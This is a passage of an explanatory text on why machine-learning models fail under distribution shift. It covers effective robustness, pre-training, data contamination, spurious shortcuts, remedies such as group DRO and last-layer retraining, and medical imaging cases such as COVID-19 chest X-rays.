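Retraining on recent data helps only once those data include the new conditions. Suppose a hospital that has treated only adults opens a children's ward. Its sepsis model will score the first child who arrives, but the adult records it was trained on don't show that a heart rate of 120, a warning sign in a resting adult, is normal in a toddler.

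### What the training data leave open

Many models can fit the same training data equally well and still disagree about other cases. Cohen-Wang and colleagues prove a version of this for logistic regression, which multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and turns the sum into a probability:

P(Y = 1|x) = 1/(1 + e^(−w·x)).

Training begins with some initial weights, w_init, and uses gradient descent, which repeatedly nudges the weights in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. The theorem has two conditions. Some feature, or some combination of features, must be zero in every training case, so that the training inputs fill only part of the space of possible inputs. There must also be weights that achieve the lowest possible loss. (There are none if the model can separate the two classes perfectly, because larger weights would then always fit a little better.) With a suitable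 step size, the weights end up at

ŵ = w_data + w_⊥,

where w_data depends only on the training data and w_⊥ is the component of w_init at right angles to all the training inputs.

This happens because each step of gradient descent is a weighted sum of the training inputs, so it can't move the weights in directions at right angles to all of them. In the remaining directions, the loss is shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point, which training reaches from any starting weights.

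A classifier might tell cats from dogs using two inputs, x_1 and x_2, with weights w_1 and w_2. The input x_1 is 1 for pointed ears and −1 for floppy ones, and x_2 is 0 for a photograph taken by day and 1 for one taken at night. All the training photographs were taken by day. Three-quarters of the animals with pointed ears in these photographs are cats, as are a quarter of those with floppy ears. The best w_1 is then ln 3 ≈ 1.10, which gives an animal with pointed ears a 75% probability of being a cat. Every term in the slope of the loss with respect to w_2 is multiplied by x_2, which is always 0 in training, so w_2 keeps its initial value.

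| Starting weights | Final weights | Probability of "cat", pointed ears, day | Probability of "cat", pointed ears, night |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (1.10, 0) | 75% | 75% |
| (3, 2) | (1.10, 2) | 75% | 96% |
| (−1, −2) | (1.10, −2) | 75% | 29% |

All three models get the same score on held-out daytime photographs. Training them for longer, or on a million more daytime photographs, would not change w_2. Training on night photographs would determine its value, and so would training on artificially darkened copies of the daytime ones, provided that they look enough like real night photographs. Pre-training, in which developers first train a model on a large general dataset and then fine-tune it for the task, can instead provide a better starting value for w_2. If lighting has nothing to do with species, the right value is 0, and pre-training on photographs from all hours may bring w_2 close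 to it.

The theorem doesn't cover neural networks, whose loss is not convex. Their starting weights can affect what they learn even within the range of the data. Cohen-Wang and colleagues use the theorem for intuition, then test the idea in experiments.

### Accuracy on the line

A model can do better in new conditions because it is better overall. To find out whether a training method specifically helps with new conditions, researchers have to subtract this general improvement.

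In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 204 models that classify the photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes. One of their 213 test conditions was ImageNet-V2, a newer set of photographs that other researchers gathered by repeating the original procedure. People classify both sets about equally well. The models did worse on the new set, but among those with no special robustness training, accuracy on the old set predicted accuracy on the new one almost perfectly.

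Taori and colleagues therefore defined a model's effective robustness as

ρ(f) = acc_new(f) − β(acc_old(f)),

where β is the accuracy on the new set that the trend among ordinary models predicts. They give the example of one model whose accuracy falls from 80% to 75% and another whose accuracy falls from 90% to 76%. Suppose the trend predicts 68% for the first and 80% for the second. Their effective robustness is then +7 and −4 points, although the second model still gets slightly more of the new cases right.

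A model with high effective robustness is not necessarily useful. Some developers train models to resist adversarial examples, which are images with tiny changes designed to cause errors. On a test of consistency between neighbouring video frames, these models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points. But adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50, a common network, were on average 8.5 points less accurate on that test than the ordinary version.

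*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) extended the comparison to more than 3,000 models and to other tasks. The fit was nearly as tight for satellite images from later years (R² = 0.984) as for ImageNet-V2 (0.996). All the models stayed on the same line when the researchers varied model settings, training length and the amount of data (from 1% to 80% of one training set).

Training for longer, or on more data of the same kind, therefore often helps in new conditions, but only by as much as the gain on the ordinary test predicts. This doesn't contradict the theorem. The photographs in ImageNet-V2 resemble those in ImageNet, so the training data probably vary in most of the ways that matter for ImageNet-V2.

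Camelyon17, a dataset for detecting breast cancer that has spread, includes test slides of tissue from a hospital that is absent from the training data and uses its own staining and imaging methods. Among models that were 95% accurate on slides from familiar hospitals, accuracy at the new hospital ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%. Accuracy on slides from familiar hospitals was therefore almost useless for choosing a model to use at the new one.

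Recent work has tested whether larger models are more robust than their ordinary accuracy predicts. In *CNS-Bench* (2025), which tests image classifiers under gradually increasing disturbances, larger models lost less accuracy, seemingly because they were more accurate in general. With ordinary accuracy held fixed, size and accuracy under disturbance had a correlation of −0.358 in one family of models. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026), which applies everyday image damage to models that combine vision and language, likewise finds that robustness does not simply follow from the number of parameters.

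### What pre-training can and cannot repair

Cohen-Wang and colleagues used effective robustness to find out which failures pre-training addresses. They fitted the line to 78 models trained only on ImageNet, then compared it with 55 models pre-trained on other data and fine-tuned on ImageNet. The largest had a billion parameters and was pre-trained on two billion captioned images. None of the 55 had an effective robustness above 1.80 points on ImageNet-V2, but some were far above the line on sketches of the same kinds of object.

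The difference might arise because sketches are rare in ImageNet, so a model has to extrapolate to them, whereas ImageNet-V2 contains little that is new. To test this, the researchers altered ImageNet to create four artificial shifts. They trained one network from scratch and fine-tuned two pre-trained ones of the same basic design. One of the pre-trained networks was CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match images with captions from the web.

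| Shift | Training images | Test images | Effective robustness from pre-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tint linked to the label | Half have a tint specific to their class, half a random tint | All have a random tint | Close to zero |
| Label frequencies | 500 classes are common, 500 are rare | The common and rare classes swap | Close to zero |
| Unseen tint | No added tint | Random tints | Substantial |
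| Flip | Upright | Upside down | Substantial |

Pre-training did not help in the shifts where every kind of test image also occurred in training, but some kinds were rare or the tint was a misleading clue. It helped in the shifts where the test images were of a new kind. Cohen-Wang and colleagues conclude that, as a rule of thumb, pre-training can help a model extrapolate but does not correct biases in the fine-tuning data.

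Natural datasets fit the rule less neatly. Cohen-Wang and colleagues trained a classifier to tell ImageNet photographs from the images in each new dataset, and used it to pick out the new images that could plausibly have come from ImageNet. Pre-training helped much more with the sketches and artworks that didn't look like ImageNet photographs than with those that did. This held even after they adjusted for how hard the images were, though only 162 of 50,889 sketches fell into the ImageNet-like group. The classifier also judged 8,080 of the 10,000 photographs in ImageNet-V2 to be unlike ImageNet, but pre-training barely helped with those either. The researchers suggest that these photographs are harder rather than different in kind. If so, a classifier's ability to tell new data from old isn't enough to show that pre-training will help.

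The rule suggests using pre-training to address some failures and a small, carefully chosen dataset to address others. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, 24% of the women are blond but only 2% of the men, so a model that predicts hair colour can use gender as a clue. Researchers measured accuracy separately for blond and non-blond women and men, and judged each model by its worst group. Fine-tuning CLIP on all of CelebA gave it little effective robustness. They then fine-tuned it on just 64 images, using portraits of women and copies with the hair digitally changed to the opposite class, so that the classes differed only in hair colour. The resulting model was accurate overall and much better on its worst group, even though it had seen no men during fine-tuning. Models trained from scratch on such images needed many more of them to reach a similar accuracy.

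A team would need more than 64 images to repeat this procedure, because the researchers chose settings such as the learning rate by averaging results over 32 sets of that size, drawn from a pool of 16,000 images. The digital editing may not be essential, however. When the researchers instead used 64 unedited portraits of women, half of them blond, the model was again both accurate and robust, though less so than with edited pairs.

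A model for satellite images has to work in later years and in every region of the world. In one experiment on such images, pre-training the model and retraining its last layer on data balanced by region, a method for handling bias, mostly corrected different errors. Using both gave the highest effective robustness.

Bias and extrapolation can overlap. Pre-training did provide some robustness when 90% of the training images, instead of half, had the tint specific to their class. Images with a random tint were then so rare that handling them was close to extrapolation. Pre-training can also introduce faults. Cohen-Wang and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model pre-trained on ImageNet, which has a class for tennis balls, remained sensitive to them after fine-tuning on a dataset with no such class. A model trained from scratch on that dataset was not particularly sensitive to them.

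### Simulated damage and natural change

If a team has no data from the new conditions, it can try to simulate them. Data augmentation adds altered copies of the training examples, such as blurred, rotated or recoloured images, with their labels unchanged. This varies a feature that was previously constant, so the data can determine its weight. Augmentation fixes the failure to the extent that the alterations match the new conditions.

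Artificial corruption is a poor substitute for the real change in conditions. Taori and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.24 between models' effective robustness on artificially corrupted images and their effective robustness on ImageNet-V2. For adversarial examples, the correlation was −0.05. Most of the robustness training they examined improved results on the synthetic tests but did little on natural ones. Among the exceptions was a method that combined two kinds of augmentation, which had an effective robustness of 11.2 points on artworks and other renditions of ImageNet objects.

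Training on much larger and more varied datasets was the only approach that helped with several natural shifts, but it helped unevenly. On ImageNet-V2, a network trained on about 11,000 classes gained 2.1 points of effective robustness, while another trained on 300 million images scored −0.23.

*A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift* (Wiles, Gowal and colleagues, 2022) compared 19 methods by training more than 85,000 models on six image datasets. The tests covered features linked to the label only in training, feature values rare in training, and values absent from it. For absent values, pre-training was among the best methods overall, but its advantage came from simple artificial datasets. On tissue slides, augmentation or domain-adversarial training did best. On photographs from wildlife cameras at new locations, changing the type of network worked better than either.

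The same augmentation could help on one dataset and hurt on another. Randomly changing the colours was essential for recognising simple coloured shapes but worsened results on the tissue slides. When training data were scarce, standard augmentation did badly while pre-training still worked well. *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift* concludes that nobody can pick the best method from the dataset alone, and recommends trying augmentation first if it imitates some of the real variation in the data. Choosing a method is therefore much easier for a hospital that knows its new scanner produces darker images than for one that knows only that its model is failing.

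The gap between simulated and natural change persists in newer models. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (Jia, MaungMaung and Huy H., 2026) tests several models that link images and text on naturally misleading images, including photographs that earlier classifiers got wrong and images containing misleading words. It finds that versions of CLIP trained for robustness can be more vulnerable to such images than ordinary CLIP.

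A model that does well on one natural shift may not do well on another. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) proposes a way to check this for language models. It subtracts from each score on shifted data the part that ordinary accuracy predicts, then measures whether the remainders for two tests rise together. Without the subtraction, two unrelated tests would appear to agree merely because better models tend to do better on both.

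### When the test conditions enter the training data

Pre-trained models may succeed on sketches because their pre-training data included sketches, which is a simpler explanation than extrapolation. Developers of models such as CLIP collect images from across the web, including drawings, paintings and cartoons.

*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two ways that training data can overlap with a test of generalisation. The data may contain copies or near-copies of the test images (sample contamination) or other images of the same type (domain contamination). Some of the same researchers had earlier removed near-copies from CLIP's training data and found that the model still did well on sketches and artworks, which seemed to show real generalisation. But at least 6.4% of the remaining images, or roughly 11 million, were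 renditions of some kind.

To remove the whole category, the researchers labelled 19,000 web images by hand as photographs, renditions or ambiguous, and used most of them to train classifiers that sorted about 200 million more. They then trained versions of CLIP from scratch on 57 million images each. They also cleaned the test sets, because some that were meant to contain only renditions also contained photographs.

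| Training images | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 44 million photographs, 13 million renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random web images | 37.0% | 39.6% |

Accuracy on renditions fell by more than half when they were left out of the training data, while accuracy on photographs stayed about the same. The relative loss was similar for training sets of 4 to 57 million images, so collecting more photographs did not remove it. The model trained only on photographs scored 22.0% on renditions in the uncleaned test sets, where stray photographs made the loss look smaller.

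A model trained on more photographs still needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy. But the result changes how to read the rule of thumb, because pre-training may help with sketches largely by adding them to the training data. If so, it would help much less in conditions that the pre-training data also lack, such as images from a new type of medical scanner.

Whether a higher score reflects a fix depends on what the model will be used for. If customers search a shop's catalogue by drawing what they want, adding sketches to the training data is a real remedy, and a test on new sketches measures it fairly. The same score is weak evidence of how the model will handle infrared photographs. If the test sketches were in the training data, the score isn't good evidence even for other sketches, because the model may have memorised the ones in the test.

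A benchmark can stop measuring what it once did without anyone changing it. ImageNet-C, which uses images damaged by noise, blur and similar effects, tested unfamiliar conditions for models trained on clean ImageNet photographs. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, point out that web images already contain such damage, so it is not new to models trained on them. They designed six stranger distortions, such as rebuilding a picture as a mosaic of smaller pictures or cutting it into bent vertical strips.

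Li and colleagues also fine-tuned a large pre-trained model on more than 336,000 images with exactly these distortions. Its accuracy rose from 45.2% to 80.6% on mosaics and from 24.6% to 67.4% on images covered in stickers, while accuracy on undistorted photographs fell only from 99.8% to 99.2%. The researchers ran the experiment to show that the distorted images were still recognisable. They suspect that the model had learned cues specific to the distortions, so the higher scores may not mean that it had become robust. They don't recommend this training as a route to robustness, and they ask developers not to train on the benchmark.

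Contamination doesn't account for all the progress, however. Without any such fine-tuning, the best of the 58 vision models they tested matched or beat the best of 19 human participants on most of the distortions, which the models had probably never encountered. A few years earlier, people had been far ahead. This result is more hopeful than that of Mayilvahanan and colleagues, but the two studies tested different things. A distorted photograph keeps some of the texture that image models tend to rely on, whereas a line drawing has almost none. Mayilvahanan and colleagues also used a fairly small version of CLIP.

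### What an average over new data can hide

Several later studies dispute a conclusion that developers could draw from accuracy on the line, that improving ordinary accuracy is enough to improve accuracy on shifted data. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that errors in the training data, together with irrelevant features, can reverse the relation, so that models with higher ordinary accuracy do worse on shifted data. For example, a model might use irrelevant details to fit mislabelled cases. Relying on these details does little harm while they keep their usual values, but can cause errors once they change.

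The relation can also fail within a dataset that seems to fit it. Average accuracy on the shifted data can rise while accuracy on some cases falls, as with the retraining that helped most customers but harmed a small group.

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched the shifted data in widely used benchmarks and found groups of cases on which models with higher ordinary accuracy tended to be less accurate. Any search for subgroups can turn some up by chance, but these cases had recognisable features in common and sometimes made up over half of the shifted test set.

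*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* argues that most benchmarks show a straight-line relationship between accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar data because they leave out the changes that would hurt a model relying on a shortcut. By this account, a straight line is a reason to doubt the benchmark as a test for shortcuts rather than to trust the models. In Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications*, Salaudeen criticises the assumption that standard training on very large datasets guarantees good performance in deployment. The article describes a model that has seen cows mostly on grass and camels mostly on sand, and so takes any animal on grass for a cow. Such a model would do well on photographs of cows in unfamiliar pastures but badly on those of cows in a desert.

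## Failures caused by shortcuts in the training data

A model may label any animal on grass as a cow even if its training data included thousands of cows. It makes this error because grass predicted cows in its training photographs, and training gives weight to any feature that predicts the label.

### Why a model uses the background

In the hypothetical pet photographs described earlier, 90% of cats are indoors and 90% of dogs are outdoors. Suppose there are as many cats as dogs, and that the animal's shape points to the right species in 80% of photographs, whatever the background. (In the rest, the animal is blurred or curled up.) A model with two independent clues gets the lowest loss by adding their log-odds:

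log-odds of "cat" = ± ln(0.8/0.2) ± ln(0.9/0.1) = ± 1.39 ± 2.20.

The first term comes from the shape and the second from the background, and each is positive if its clue points to a cat. When the clues point to different answers, the background determines the output, so the model labels every indoor animal a cat.

| Share of animals in their usual setting | Accuracy with both clues | Accuracy with shape alone |
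|---|---|---|
| 90% (as in training) | 90% | 80% |
| 50% | 50% | 80% |
| 10% (correlation reversed) | 10% | 80% |

More photographs from the same source don't help, because they add nine indoor cats for every outdoor one. The model's estimate of the background's log-odds is 2.20 with either 1,000 or 100,000 photographs, but the margin of error shrinks from 0.21 to 0.02. The extra data only make the estimate of a real correlation more precise. Held-out photographs from the same source contain the correlation too, so a model that uses the background scores better on an ordinary test than one that doesn't.

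Alavi (2026) proves in *Peel, Don't Whack* that in a simple linear model with any number of independent shortcuts, each shortcut keeps a weight that reflects its log-odds in training, even with unlimited data. A clearer view of the animal could help, since a shape feature that was right 95% of the time would have log-odds of 2.94 and outweigh the background. But if shape and background are both always right in training, the photographs don't show which is more reliable, and gradient descent favours the feature with the larger numerical values. If the background feature is twice as large as the shape feature, it also gets twice the weight, so it contributes four times as much to the prediction and the model labels an outdoor cat a dog.

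### Taking weight off the shortcut

The standard remedies start by sorting the training cases into groups by label and shortcut. Sorting 10,000 of the pet photographs this way would give 4,500 indoor cats, 500 outdoor cats, 500 indoor dogs and 4,500 outdoor dogs.

Balancing keeps 500 photographs from each group. Half the animals of each species are now indoors, so the background no longer predicts the species (its log-odds are ln(0.5/0.5) = 0) and the model has to use shape. Its accuracy on outdoor cats and indoor dogs rises from 0% to 80%, but its accuracy on photographs with the original mix of backgrounds falls from 90% to 80%. Balancing also discards 8,000 photographs. Reweighting keeps them all and counts each outdoor cat and indoor dog nine times, but these 1,000 photographs then carry half the total weight, and a large network may memorise them.

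Another method, group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation), chooses the parameters θ that minimise the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

minimise over θ: max over groups g of (average loss in group g).

At each step, the algorithm measures every group's loss, gives more weight to the groups with high losses and adjusts the model. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) warns that a large network can do well on every group in training but badly on one in testing, unless developers use strong regularisation, which keeps the model from fitting its training data too closely. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) adds that if one group has many wrong labels, its loss stays high and the model may fit those errors.

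Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, propose a remedy that takes less computation. They train a network on all the data in the ordinary way, then discard its last layer, which turns the extracted features into a prediction, and freeze the rest. They fit a new last layer on a small dataset with equal numbers of examples from each group, using a penalty that pushes the weights of unhelpful features to zero. In their main experiments, they drew ten random balanced datasets from the validation set and averaged the weights fitted to each.

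They compared methods on four standard datasets. Waterbirds consists of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds that usually match the type of bird, and its smallest group has 56 of the 4,795 training images. In CelebA, the portrait collection described earlier, gender is the shortcut for hair colour. In MultiNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, and words such as "never" are the shortcut. In CivilComments, the task is to identify toxic online comments, and the groups depend on whether a comment mentions, for example, a religion. The table gives accuracy on the worst group.

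| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 74.9% | 46.9% | 65.9% | 55.6% |
| Training on a balanced subset | 89.1% | 85.6% | 68.9% | not reported |
| Group DRO | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% | 69.9% |
| New last layer on balanced data | 92.9% | 88.3% | 74.7% | 70.1% |

The new last layer raised worst-group accuracy by 9 to 41 points. Average accuracy, weighted by how common each group was in training, fell by 1 to 5 points.

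The rest of the network did not change, so it must already have been extracting features of the birds themselves, and the old last layer gave them too little weight. Kirichenko and colleagues also tested this directly by replacing the backgrounds with plain grey. Worst-group accuracy for an ordinarily trained network rose from 73.8% to 93.7%. A network trained on data with no mismatched backgrounds scored 38.4% on normal images and 94% on grey ones, close to the 95.5% of a network trained only on grey images.

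These networks had been pre-trained on ImageNet, which may have supplied the bird features. But the researchers found similar results in small networks trained from scratch on images with an easy digit (the shortcut) in the top half and a harder picture in the bottom half. A new last layer could recover the harder feature if the digit was misleading in even 1% of training cases. It had trouble when the digit was never misleading and the harder picture was a photograph of a car or truck.

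Last-layer retraining was also less effective when the features the network had already learned suited the task poorly. Image classifiers often rely on texture instead of shape. Retraining the last layer on images stripped of their natural textures raised the share of decisions based on shape from 21.4% to 34.0%, while training a whole network on such images raised it to 81.4%. Both methods reduced accuracy on ordinary photographs by at least 10 percentage points.

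The frozen features still encode the background after this repair. A later round of ordinary fine-tuning on unbalanced photographs could therefore make the model rely on the background again, so a team that retrains regularly would need to repeat the balancing each time.

### When one repair exposes another shortcut

All these remedies require someone to know what the shortcut is. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) tested what happens when there are two shortcuts and the developers know about only one. They made a dataset called UrbanCars by pasting city cars (such as sedans) and country cars (such as trucks) onto city or country backgrounds, next to an object such as a fire hydrant or a cow. The background and the object each matched the type of car 95% of the time. The table shows how many points of accuracy each model lost, relative to images like those in training,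 when the background, the object or both were misleading.

| Method | Shortcut labels used in training | Misleading background | Misleading object | Both misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| Group DRO | Background | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| Group DRO | Object | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| Group DRO | Both | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |

When the researchers labelled only the background, the loss from a misleading background nearly disappeared, but the loss from a misleading object more than doubled. Last-layer retraining had the same side effect, but milder. A team that tested only for the labelled shortcut would have missed this side effect and reported a success.

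Li and colleagues describe this as amplifying the other shortcut, but Alavi's analysis suggests that the other shortcut need not gain any weight. Suppose that 85% of the dogs in the pet photographs wear a lead and 85% of the cats don't, which gives the lead log-odds of 1.73. For an indoor dog with a clear shape and a lead, the model adds 1.39 for the shape and 1.73 for the lead, then subtracts 2.20 for the background. The total is 0.92, so the model correctly labels it a dog. If the team removes the correlation with leads, the total becomes 1.39 − 2.20 = −0.81, and the model labels the dog a cat. The background has the same weight as before, but the lead no longer offsets it.

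In Alavi's linear model, removing a shortcut can make some groups worse but never lowers accuracy on the worst group. The UrbanCars results fit this, since the drop in accuracy when both clues were misleading shrank from 69 points to between 55 and 57. Real networks may not behave as the linear model predicts. *MiMu* (2025), which proposes a method for handling several shortcuts at once, says that the effects of their interaction are still unknown.

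Li and colleagues also found an unintended shortcut in ImageNet. Many of its training photographs of cartons carry a Chinese watermark, and adding a similar watermark to every test image cut a standard network's accuracy from 76.1% to 49.4%. Training on images with altered textures, which is meant to reduce reliance on texture, made the network slightly more likely to treat the watermark as evidence of a carton. Versions of CLIP also relied on the watermark, because they had learned the same bias in pre-training from web photographs of cartons.

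Their own remedy trains a separate last layer for each kind of altered image, plus a classifier that weights each layer's output. On UrbanCars, it reduced the three losses to 2.1, 2.7 and 5.9 points. It doesn't need a shortcut label for every image, but developers still have to know which shortcuts exist.

Alavi's method tests for shortcuts by editing images. One program proposes a change that should not affect the label, such as a new background, and a second checks that the animal is still intact. If the edit changes the model's output more than irrelevant edits do, the model is using the edited feature. The team then trains the model on edited images to break the correlation between that feature and the label.

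The checking program can make mistakes, for instance by accepting an image in which the editor has turned a cat into something more like a dog. If the shape is right with probability p and one shortcut of reliability r remains, the worst group stays correct in Alavi's linear model only while the share of bad edits is below

(p − r)/(2p − 1).

With p = 0.8 and r = 0.7, the limit is about 17%. With no other shortcut, r is 0.5 and the limit is 50%. The limit can be far lower when the training data contain no exceptions to the remaining shortcut. In one simulation without such exceptions, a single bad edit among 1,000 examples reduced worst-group accuracy to zero, although regularisation restored some tolerance of bad edits. With automatically generated edits, the full method did better than ordinary training on five of six benchmarks, but worse than it did with exact edits.

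### How a second hospital can add a shortcut

Adding data from a second source, a natural response to a model that relies on the peculiarities of the first, can lower accuracy for some groups. Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *When More is Less*, tested this on four large collections of chest X-rays with nine labels. They trained one model on a single hospital's images and another on the same images plus those from a second hospital, then tested both models on both hospitals. In 47 of 108 comparisons, the added images lowered accuracy on the worst-performing group, with groups defined by hospital and disease, even though those images came from one of the hospitals used for testing.

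The proposed explanation is that pooling images from different hospitals creates a correlation between hospital and disease. About 6.8% of the images in the Boston collection show pneumonia, compared with 1.3% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH). An image's source can't help predict pneumonia within either collection, but in the pooled data, a Boston image is more than five times as likely to show pneumonia as an NIH image. The source is also easy for a network to detect. Using only a patch of 8 by 8 pixels from the centre of an image, a network could identify which of the four collections it came from 73% of the time, compared with 25% by guessing.

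A model that uses the hospital as a clue to disease should get better at classifying sick patients from the hospital with more disease and healthy patients from the hospital with less, and worse at classifying everyone else. Compton and colleagues found this pattern in 37 of the 47 cases where adding the second hospital's data hurt performance.

Some of the harm may occur simply because adding many healthy patients lowers the model's risk estimates for everyone. More sick patients then fall below a fixed threshold, even if the model does not use the hospital to predict disease. The losses did tend to be larger when disease was rarer in the added data. A team could repair this part of the harm by changing the threshold, and should try that before looking for a shortcut.

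Discarding patients, mostly healthy ones, to make disease equally common in both hospitals' data improved on plain pooling in 45 of the 47 cases. However, the balanced model was better than the one trained on a single hospital in only 33 of those. In the 61 comparisons where the second hospital had helped, balancing made the result worse 26 times, probably because it discarded useful data.

### COVID-19 X-rays

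Early in the pandemic, many researchers trained models to detect COVID-19 using positive X-rays from one source and negative ones from another. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020), DeGrave, Janizek and Lee reproduced this approach with 408 positive images from published papers and websites, and 112,120 negative ones from a single US hospital. The models did well on held-out images from the same sources but lost half of their predictive performance on images from Spain.

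The researchers edited the images to find out what the models were using. X-rays carry small letters that mark the patient's left or right side, and the style of these markers differed between the sources. Swapping the markers between one COVID-negative and one COVID-positive image multiplied the model's odds of COVID-19 by about a million for the negative patient and divided them by about 280 for the positive patient. Swapping random patches of the same size had far less effect.

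The researchers also ruled out some other explanations. Simpler models had the same problem. So did models tested only against cases in which a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19, so a difference in what counted as a positive case is an unlikely cause. Models trained on the Spanish images, where both classes came from the same region, showed a similar drop in performance on the original data.

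Reweighting can't repair the original dataset, because all the positive images come from one source and all the negative images come from another. In an article from the University of Washington's Allen School (2021), Janizek said existing corrections fail when outcome and source match perfectly. The remedy is to collect different data. Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* reports the researchers' advice that every hospital in a study should supply both positive and negative cases.

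Later work has made such shortcuts easier to look for. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* uses detectors that each respond to one kind of shortcut. If a detector can separate positive from negative images, the dataset contains that shortcut. The detectors found differences in sharpness and contrast between the positive and negative images in COVIDx, an early public dataset built by computer scientists, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals. Those three datasets could still contain shortcuts for which there was no detector.

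*Mask of Truth* describes a test that hides parts of an image to check whether a model depends on irrelevant regions. The test found strong evidence of shortcuts in chest X-rays. For glaucoma, an eye disease, the accuracy figures showed no sign of a shortcut, but the paper warns that a model can focus on the right part of the eye and still use the wrong feature there.

### Corrections that don't transfer

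A correction can work at the hospital that developed it and fail at another. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from Boston. Models trained to detect disease also encoded patients' age, sex and race, and those that encoded them more strongly had larger gaps in error rates between groups. For example, the rate at which ordinary models missed an enlarged heart differed by 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80.

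In Boston, group DRO and methods that remove demographic information from the features could close such gaps with little loss of AUROC, although in some cases the predicted probabilities became less accurate for some groups than for others.

The researchers then tested the models on five other collections, from the United States, Spain and Vietnam. For each of 16 combinations of disease and demographic attribute, they checked whether models with smaller gaps in Boston also had smaller gaps elsewhere. The correlation was 0.98 in one combination, positive but below 0.5 in three, and negative in five. So in about half of the combinations, a small gap in Boston poorly predicted a small gap elsewhere.

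This doesn't prove that the shortcut survived the correction, because a new hospital can create a gap of its own. In another experiment, an ordinary model trained in California wrongly cleared sick men and sick women at almost the same rate. In Boston, the rate rose by 3.9 points for women but only 0.8 points for men. Yang and colleagues conclude that a team also has to account for how moving the model affects each group.

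They also looked for a better way to choose a model when data are available from only one hospital. Choosing the model whose features revealed least about patients' demographics led to smaller gaps elsewhere than choosing the one with the smallest gap in Boston. The review *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) reports a similar intervention on a model for tissue images. Removing hospital information from the model's features lowered the AUROC for identifying the hospital from 0.948 to 0.579, close to guessing, while the AUROC for identifying disease fell only from 0.982 to 0.961. In *MIMM-X*, Fay, Reguigui and colleagues (2025) extend the idea to several shortcuts at once and report success on three medical image datasets.

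Such removal can go too far. The review points out that a model may encode the hospital or a patient's sex without using it, and that forcing a model to ignore a feature can remove legitimate information. Yang and colleagues give the example of breast cancer, where a model should use sex to the extent that it affects risk.

### Can a shortcut be harmless?

Removing a shortcut makes a model less accurate if the correlation behind it is stable. The pet classifier is right 90% of the time when it uses the background and 80% when it doesn't. Using the background helps as long as more than 80% of animals are in their usual setting. If a photo app's users keep their cats indoors and walk their dogs, there is no obvious reason to lose 10 percentage points of accuracy by removing the shortcut.

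A team can't tell from the training data alone whether a correlation will last. Alavi notes that two causal explanations can fit exactly the same data but imply that different features are stable. The team therefore has to ask what produces the correlation and what could end it. For example, cats are indoors because their owners keep them there, and that is unlikely to change by next month. The style of a marker on an X-ray may change as soon as the hospital buys a new machine.

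The team can also track the correlation over time using random samples of newly labelled photographs. A sample of 400 gives the share of animals in their usual setting to within about 3 points, precise enough to notice a fall from 90% towards 80%. Samples from several places are better still, because a correlation that holds in very different places is less likely to be a local accident. The team can measure how much a model depends on the background by swapping backgrounds and counting the changed predictions. It should repeat this test for each new version, since two training runs can differ in what they rely on.

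Even if a model's average accuracy stays stable, it can still fail on cases where the shortcut doesn't hold. An animal shelter that photographs its dogs indoors would get a wrong answer for every dog, so the team also has to decide whether the people affected can accept those errors.

A shortcut can also hold at every hospital and still defeat the purpose of the model. DeGrave and colleagues found that differences in how patients were positioned carried over from one of their datasets to the other, so some of the accuracy their models kept on images from new hospitals may not have come from signs of disease. *SHORTKIT-ML* lists chest drains among the known shortcuts for pneumothorax, a collapsed lung. Doctors insert a drain to treat the condition, so the correlation is likely to hold wherever they do so. But a model that relies on drains identifies patients whom doctors have already diagnosed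 and can miss those who still need treatment.

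## Training on the failing cases

If a model that detects collapsed lungs misses patients who don't yet have a chest drain, an obvious response is to collect X-rays of such patients and train the model on them. Teams do this with many kinds of failure, often without knowing the cause. They gather the cases the model got wrong, find and label similar ones, fine-tune the model on them, and test it again. Ribeiro and Lundberg (2022), in *Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models*, built this loop into a tool called AdaTest, in which a language model writes test sentences with feedback from a person. As Microsoft's *Partnering people with large language models to find and fix bugs* (2022) points out, such tests are also labelled data, so a team can train on them.

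A retest after training on failing cases has to cover the known failures, unseen cases of the same kind, and other cases the update might have broken.

### Choosing similar cases

To collect similar cases, a team has to decide what the failures have in common. *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* (Gao, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) compares two ways of doing this for image classifiers. Domino, an automatic method, groups a model's errors and writes a caption for each group. With AdaVision, the paper's own tool, a person types a description such as "stop sign" and marks whether the model handled the retrieved images correctly. AdaVision then searches five billion web images for more that resemble both the description and the failures.

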